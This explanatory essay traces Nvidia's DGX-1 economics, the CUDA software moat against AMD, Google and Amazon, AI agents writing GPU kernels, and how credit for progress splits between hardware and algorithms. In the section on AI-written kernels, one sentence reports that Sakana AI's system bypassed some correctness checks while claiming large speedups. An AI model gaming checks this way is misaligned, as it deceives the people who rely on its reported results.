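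Nvidia gave the machine's speed as 170 TFLOPS, which is eight times the P100's half-precision peak. The machine's single-precision peak is about 85 TFLOPS, some 27 times that of the two cards that trained AlexNet. Huang said the DGX-1 could train AlexNet in about two hours. The original run took five to six days, roughly 66 times as long. Huang's figure is plausible. If the run had the same 4.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations, the DGX-1 would have averaged 64 TFLOPS, or 38% of its half-precision peak. In single precision it would have needed 75% of the peak, which is hard to believe for a whole training run, so half precision probably accounts for much of the difference between the 27-fold increase in peak speed and the 66-fold increase in training speed.

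### Was it worth 250 servers?

Nvidia (2016) said in its press release that the DGX-1 had "the equivalent throughput of 250 x86 servers", meaning servers with ordinary CPUs. But in the launch talk, Huang said that training AlexNet took two hours on the DGX-1 and 150 hours on one server with two Xeons, a ratio of 75. The Next Platform, a trade publication, attributed the difference to servers losing efficiency as they are added to a cluster, which means that about 250 would be needed to train AlexNet in two hours. Nvidia estimated the cluster's speed from an article by Intel rather than measuring it, according to a footnote to the press release.

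The estimate may be fair for someone who needs a single network as soon as possible. But throughput is the amount of work done in a given time, and 75 servers each training its own network would finish as many AlexNets in a week as the DGX-1. Researchers often want many runs at once, to compare different settings. An infographic from Nvidia (2016) later gave an even lower ratio for a larger network called VGG-D, 58 times the speed of one server with newer CPUs. Nvidia returned to the figure of 250 in its annual review the following spring.

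The CPU times also changed. In 2015 Huang said that a 16-core CPU needed 43 days to train AlexNet. At that rate, two such CPUs sharing the work perfectly would have needed more than 500 hours, but a year later the time given for a two-CPU server was 150 hours. The CPUs were not three times as fast, so most of the improvement probably came from better CPU code.

Huang priced the 250-server cluster at $4.5 million to $5 million, which The Next Platform called "a little steep". At his figure of $10,000 a server, 75 servers would cost $750,000, nearly six times the price of a DGX-1, which is still a strong argument for GPUs.

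That argument is weaker for the DGX-1, because a buyer could also get GPUs more cheaply. A server with eight of Nvidia's older K80 cards cost $60,000 to $70,000. The 2015 DevBox fits Nvidia's description of the four-GPU Maxwell system that the DGX-1 beat by a factor of 12, and it cost less than an eighth as much. On that comparison, the DGX-1 gave only about 1.4 times as much training per dollar, so early buyers were paying largely to train faster. The Next Platform guessed that each P100 accounted for about $10,500 of the price, and expected this to fall as production grew and Intel brought out competing chips.

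### The machine for OpenAI

One of the first DGX-1s went to OpenAI in August 2016. OpenAI was then a nonprofit laboratory less than a year old, and Ilya Sutskever of the AlexNet team was one of its founders. Elon Musk, who was helping to fund it, had joined Huang on stage at the 2015 keynote and said that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In April 2016 Musk emailed Huang about acquiring a DGX-1 for the laboratory. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *The email from Elon Musk on behalf of OpenAI to Jensen Huang*, the email later became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

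Accounts differ on whether Nvidia gave OpenAI the machine or sold it. TOP500's *NVIDIA Delivers DGX-1 Supercomputer in a Box to OpenAI* gave the list price as $129,000 and said it was unclear whether OpenAI had paid or made another arrangement. Musk's request for a machine doesn't prove that OpenAI paid for it. Huang later put the price at $300,000, but the list price published at the time is better evidence.

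OpenAI said it would use the DGX-1 to train larger networks in less time, including language models that learned from Reddit conversations. The delivery may not have been a sale, and if it was, the revenue hardly mattered to Nvidia. TOP500 called the delivery good publicity for a company that wanted Pascal to become the standard chip for machine learning.

### What deep learning earned

Fiscal 2017 ran from February 2016 to January 2017, so it includes the launches of both the P100 and the DGX-1. Nvidia (2017) reported data-center revenue of $830 million for the year, up about 145%. The table gives revenue in billions of dollars.

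| Fiscal year | Total | Gaming | Data center | Data-center share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4.68 | 2.06 | 0.32 | 7% |
| 2016 | 5.01 | 2.82 | 0.34 | 7% |
| 2017 | 6.91 | 4.06 | 0.83 | 12% |

Fiscal 2016 began just before the keynote in which Huang linked everything he presented to deep learning, but data-center revenue grew by only about 7% that year. Growth jumped in fiscal 2017 and was still accelerating at the end of the year, when fourth-quarter data-center sales were three times those of a year earlier. Interest had grown much faster than revenue. Huang wrote in Nvidia's essay in late 2016 that the number of developers using GPUs for deep learning had risen 25-fold in two years. Many of them were probably students and researchers with only one or two GPUs.

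Gaming still paid for most of this. Total revenue grew by $1.9 billion in fiscal 2017, with about $1.2 billion of the increase coming from gaming and about half a billion from the data center business. A full year of data-center sales was less than half the $2 billion that Pascal had cost to develop.

The $830 million is also only a rough guide to Nvidia's AI revenue. It includes sales of GPUs to laboratories for scientific computing, for which Nvidia had built the double-precision units. But the Titan X cards that research groups bought to train networks were gaming products, so Nvidia probably counted those sales as gaming revenue.

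Most of the AI revenue in the data-center figure likely came from a few large internet companies. Huang said at the launch that they would get most of the first P100s. Nvidia quoted Facebook's chief technology officer as saying that Facebook alone had GPUs with a combined peak of more than 40,000 TFLOPS. That equals the peak of nearly 6,000 M40s. The DGX-1 can't have contributed much by comparison, since even a thousand at list price would have brought in $129 million. Nvidia itself used 124 to build a supercomputer called SaturnV.

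Data-center revenue first passed gaming revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2020, when it reached $1.75 billion and gaming brought in $1.65 billion. Nvidia had just bought Mellanox, which made the DGX-1's InfiniBand cards, and gaming would have stayed ahead a little longer without Mellanox's sales. Fiscal 2023 was the first full year in which data-center revenue was higher. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, the data-center business brought in $51.2 billion of Nvidia's $57.0 billion in revenue, and gaming brought in $4.3 billion. At that rate, the data-center business took in as much every day and a half as it had in all of fiscal 2017.

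## 2017 to 2026: CUDA's hold on developers and the part hardware plays in progress

In 2017 Nvidia's rival AMD released the MI25, a data-center GPU with a single-precision peak of 12.3 TFLOPS, slightly more than the 10.6 of Nvidia's P100. The MI25 made little difference to deep learning researchers because their programs ran on CUDA, which ran only on Nvidia's chips. Investors call this advantage Nvidia's software moat, because code, tools and skills built on CUDA are expensive to move to another company's hardware.

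### What a developer has to replace

A researcher who needs a convolution usually writes one line in a framework such as PyTorch, Facebook's successor to Torch. The framework calls a routine in cuDNN, the routine starts a GPU kernel, and CUDA's compiler and driver turn that kernel into instructions for the particular chip. AMD has a counterpart to each of these layers.

| Layer | Nvidia | AMD | Work needed to switch |
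|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Data-center GPUs | Instinct GPUs | Buy and install new machines |
| Platform | CUDA | ROCm, with a language called HIP | Translate and recompile every kernel |
| Libraries | cuDNN, NCCL | MIOpen, RCCL | Find a match for each routine and check its speed |
| Framework | PyTorch | PyTorch built for ROCm | Install it and test |
| Users' own work | Custom kernels, habits, know-how | Little of it carries over | Rewrite, retune and retrain staff |

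A program that uses only standard PyTorch operations needs few changes to run on AMD's GPUs. Custom kernels are harder to port. Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, while AMD's data-center GPUs have generally used groups of 64, so a kernel that sums numbers within a group may give wrong answers if it is translated literally. A correct translation can still be slow, because the best tile size depends on the amount of on-chip memory.

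AMD can't start from Nvidia's code either. Stapleton's *Reverse Engineering the CUDA Software Stack* (2026) points out that the compiler, the driver library and the mathematics libraries are proprietary. 凤凰网's *英伟达护城河告急* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article, adds to the list debugging tools and the software that makes thousands of chips work together on one training run.

The strength of CUDA's hold depends on the customer. In *Nvidia Without Huang*, Pearlman (2026) describes shopping for a GPU machine as a computational chemist. All the software Pearlman wanted supported only Nvidia, and adapting it for AMD would have cost far more than the cheaper machine saved. Suppose a port costs $5 million and the rival chips are 20% cheaper. The saving is $40,000 on a $200,000 machine and $200 million on a $1 billion order. The port costs about the same either way, so a company with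 a few models and enormous chip orders can leave CUDA long before a chemistry laboratory can.

### Why OpenCL and ROCm fell behind

An open alternative to CUDA had existed since December 2008, when the Khronos Group, an industry consortium, published OpenCL. OpenCL programs could run on Nvidia and AMD GPUs and on CPUs, but not necessarily fast on all of them. Kernels tuned for one type of hardware often lose much of their efficiency on another, according to *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020). No member of the consortium had as much to gain from writing an OpenCL counterpart to cuDNN and retuning it for every new chip as Nvidia had from cuDNN. Since the popular frameworks already worked with cuDNN, researchers who built on one another's published code mostly ended up using CUDA too.

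AMD launched ROCm in 2016 and MIOpen, its equivalent of cuDNN, the year after. AMD's programming interface, HIP, was so similar to CUDA that a program could translate most CUDA kernels automatically. The Toronto group had learned on cheap Nvidia gaming cards, but ROCm supported few of AMD's, so students could not easily do the same with AMD.

AMD's software was also unreliable. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) recall in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* that it was broken when their firm, SemiAnalysis, first wrote about it, and that they gave AMD no chance of closing the gap. Microsoft dropped AMD after the MI300X chip of 2023, partly because of poor software and faulty memory. By July 2026 Microsoft was a customer again, and Shan and colleagues gave AMD "a great chance of success" if it could fix its production problems and find more GPUs for its own programmers.

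### Google's chips and portable code

Google got around the moat by owning every layer. It has used its own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), since 2015. The first version only ran networks that other machines had trained. It had a grid of 256 × 256 multipliers for 8-bit numbers, working at 700 million cycles a second:

$$65{,}536 \times 2 \times 0.7 \times 10^{9} \approx 92 \times 10^{12} \text{ operations per second.}$$

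The second version of Google's TPU, introduced in 2017, could train neural networks as well as run them. Google wrote the framework, TensorFlow, and the compiler, XLA, and the chip's first users were Google's own engineers, so the company did not have to persuade outside developers to use it.

XLA takes the whole list of operations in a network and generates code for a CPU, a GPU or a TPU. Because it processes the operations together, it can merge them. If a convolution and the max(0, *x*) step after it run separately, the chip writes the convolution's results to memory and then reads them back. With merged code, the chip applies the second step before the results leave the chip.

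Triton, a language that OpenAI released in 2021, is for people who still want to write kernels. The programmer describes what happens to a whole tile of a matrix, and the compiler decides how to divide the tile among threads and when to load data into on-chip memory. Those decisions differ a lot between chips, so leaving them to the compiler makes a kernel much easier to move to another chip, but doesn't guarantee that it will run fast there. AMD's *GEAK V3* describes an AI agent that tunes kernels for AMD GPUs in three languages, including Triton.

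Amazon also makes AI chips, Trainium and Inferentia, but it needs cloud customers to use them, and those customers already have code written for CUDA. According to internal Amazon documents reported by Business Insider, CUDA was the main obstacle to the chips' adoption.

The largest laboratories have moved furthest from Nvidia. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs. Anthropic uses Trainium, TPUs and AMD GPUs as well as Nvidia's, according to Forkast. In July 2026 AMD announced that Anthropic would install up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's next GPUs, in a system designed for both training and running models. SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic also plans its own chip.

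Nvidia still sells most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures this in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of the H100, Nvidia's 2022 data-center GPU, and multiplying by the number of chips. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* reports that Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or 65.5% of the total for the five companies listed. Google followed with 976,000, AMD with 226,000, Amazon with 221,000 and Huawei with 132,000. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026), which summarizes Epoch AI's estimates, also puts Nvidia's share above 60%.

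These are rough figures. Most of Epoch AI's ranges allow for an error of about 1.5 times in either direction, though its Nvidia estimates are the firmest. If the figures for all four rivals were wrong by that much, Nvidia's share would be anywhere from 56% to 74%. Peak speed is also a poor guide to how well the software uses a chip. Still, Google held the most AI computing power at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to TPUs.

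### Kernels written by AI

If CUDA's advantage rests largely on skilled labor, it should shrink once AI can do that work. Early results were poor. In KernelBench, a Stanford benchmark of 250 tasks from February 2025, the best models wrote kernels that were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch's on fewer than 20% of the tasks. The same month, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced large speedups from an AI system that wrote CUDA kernels, then acknowledged that the system had bypassed some of the correctness checks.

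By the summer of 2026 the claims were much larger. The founder of the startup Infinity told Business Insider that its agents had rebuilt a CUDA-like set of software for the chip company D-Matrix in 10 hours. At an AMD event in July, Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, described a port to AMD's MI355X. According to 李's *一周末打通AMD全套适配*, the team had expected a big project, but one engineer set Claude to work on a single rack of machines and left it running over the weekend. By Monday one of Anthropic's leading models was running on the chips, and its performance had climbed throughout the weekend. Shan and colleagues say the engineer was Brown.

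In November Anthropic said that the work had taken about three days instead of up to 12 months, and that Claude had written almost all the kernels, according to Downing (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*. This may be the same port, since a weekend that ends on Monday is about three days. In a note that month, the JPMorgan strategist Michael Cembalest reportedly wrote that the moat had "drained" in three days.

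That goes too far, because the three days covered only prompt processing for one model, which is half of running a language model. The chip handles all the words of a prompt in parallel, much like the large matrix multiplications in cuDNN. It then generates the answer piece by piece, reading the model's weights from memory each time, which needs different tuning. Training needs further work. There is also little public evidence of how fast the port ran. A rising curve means that Claude was improving the code, but the ported model could still have run much slower than it does on Nvidia's chips.

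Even so, cutting porting time from months to days seriously weakens the software part of Nvidia's moat. An agent porting a kernel can try thousands of variants and compare their output with that of the CUDA version. Shan and colleagues think AMD is well placed to benefit because its compiler and most of its kernels are open source, so agents can read and change them. Nvidia also uses coding agents to develop CUDA faster and test it more widely. This helps it stay ahead on new features but doesn't make customers' existing code harder to port.

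### Supply, networks and reliability

Nvidia's advantage has never come from software alone. ARPU's *The Wrong Nvidia Moat* calls the CUDA explanation too simple and points to the networks that connect Nvidia's chips and the industry's difficulty in building enough alternatives quickly.

AMD's 2026 system, Helios, supports this. Its chip, the MI455X, has more memory than Nvidia's new Rubin (432 GB against 288) and a slightly higher peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Each rack connects 72 of these chips, but AMD has to buy the switches from Broadcom, and up to 85% of the connections between the GPUs and the switches need an extra chip to clean up the signal. A rack needs more than 550 of these extra chips, while Nvidia's equivalent needs none. Shan and colleagues report that these connections have been unreliable and that production has started slowly.

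The MI455X also has a completely different instruction set from the MI355X, so much of the code from that weekend in July will need rewriting for the chips Anthropic has actually ordered. If Claude can redo it in a few days, this hardly matters. But every agent needs GPUs to test its kernels on, and AMD is short of them. Nvidia's programmers have more than ten times as much stable capacity.

AMD has offered OpenAI and Meta stock deals that could be worth about 105% of what they pay for the hardware, if they buy enough and AMD's share price reaches $600. AMD would probably not need to offer so much if its chips were easy to substitute for Nvidia's.

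### The hardware lottery

AMD's shortage is a small example of how software depends on the chips available to develop it. Hooker makes a broader argument about AI research. She uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks are Hooker's main example. Researchers had both backpropagation and convolutional networks by the end of the 1980s, but CPUs were bad at large matrix multiplications. Engineers built special chips for neural networks around 1990, but these soon disappeared because custom silicon was expensive and there was no consumer market to pay for it. The popular AI languages of the time, Lisp and Prolog, suited programs made of logical rules, which gave researchers another reason to work on those instead. GPUs had a consumer market in video games,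 and Hooker calls their later use for neural networks a "hardware fluke".

The early history of CUDA mostly supports this, since Huang was not thinking of neural networks at the time. However, Hooker overstates the advantage of GPUs by comparing Google's 16,000 CPU cores with four GPUs at Stanford, because the Stanford group used 12.

But this history shows hardware holding back a good idea for decades, not making a worse idea win. Hooker's example of the second is capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to keep better track of how the parts of an object fit together. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, because their unusual steps don't reduce to big matrix multiplications. They might have beaten ordinary convolutional networks on a chip made for them, but nobody knows, and Hooker accepts that such counterfactuals are hard to test.

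The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is a clearer case of an idea that suited the chips. Older language networks read text one word at a time, which leaves most of a GPU idle. Google researchers designed the transformer in 2017 to process all the words of a training text in parallel, and trained it on one machine with eight P100s, as many as in a DGX-1. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimized for transformers could now hold back text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and then refines it in several steps.

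*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can also direct the design of hardware, partly by creating a market for it. Nvidia, for example, built its Tensor Cores only after neural networks had become a large enough market to justify them. "Lottery" therefore describes what happened before 2012 better than what came after. This influence on design also makes Hooker's worry about newcomers more serious, because each generation of chips fits the established methods more closely.

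### Measuring hardware against algorithms

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then both at OpenAI, tried in 2020 to measure how much algorithms had contributed. (This is the same Brown who later described the AMD port.) They found that by 2019 a network could reach AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less computing than AlexNet had needed in 2012. At the speed Huang gave for the DGX-1, that would cut the training run from two hours to under three minutes. Over the same seven years, chips that doubled in performance for the price every two years would have improved by

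$$2^{7/2} \approx 11 \text{ times,}$$

so on this task algorithms gained more than hardware. The figure of 44 works out at about 1.7 times a year. It counts operations, so it leaves out software like cuDNN, which gets more operations per second from the same chip.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. Their estimate draws on many benchmarks for newer models, so it isn't strictly comparable with the earlier rate, which comes from a single image-recognition task. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips added each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023.

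Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithms had driven most of the recent gains in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. That number is still about 200 million times the operations in one AlexNet training run, so hardware and the money spent on it have clearly mattered a great deal over the longer period. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

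Those two statements are consistent if research counts as a use of hardware. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of it went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. Researchers find better algorithms largely by trying things, as Krizhevsky did during his year of retraining AlexNet, and faster chips let them try more.

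This makes any division of the credit depend on a guess. Suppose a laboratory's algorithms become six times as efficient in a year in which its computing power grows 2.5 times. Together that is a 15-fold gain. Because the gains multiply, the natural way to divide them is by their logarithms, which gives algorithms

$$\frac{\ln 6}{\ln 15} \approx 66\%$$

and hardware the other 34%. But suppose that without the new chips the researchers would have run fewer experiments and improved their algorithms only threefold. Then half of the sixfold gain also depended on the hardware, and the hardware's share becomes

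$$\frac{\ln (2.5 \times 2)}{\ln 15} \approx 59\%.$$

The threefold figure is invented. To measure the real figure, a laboratory would have to keep its research computing constant for a year while its competitors kept buying chips.
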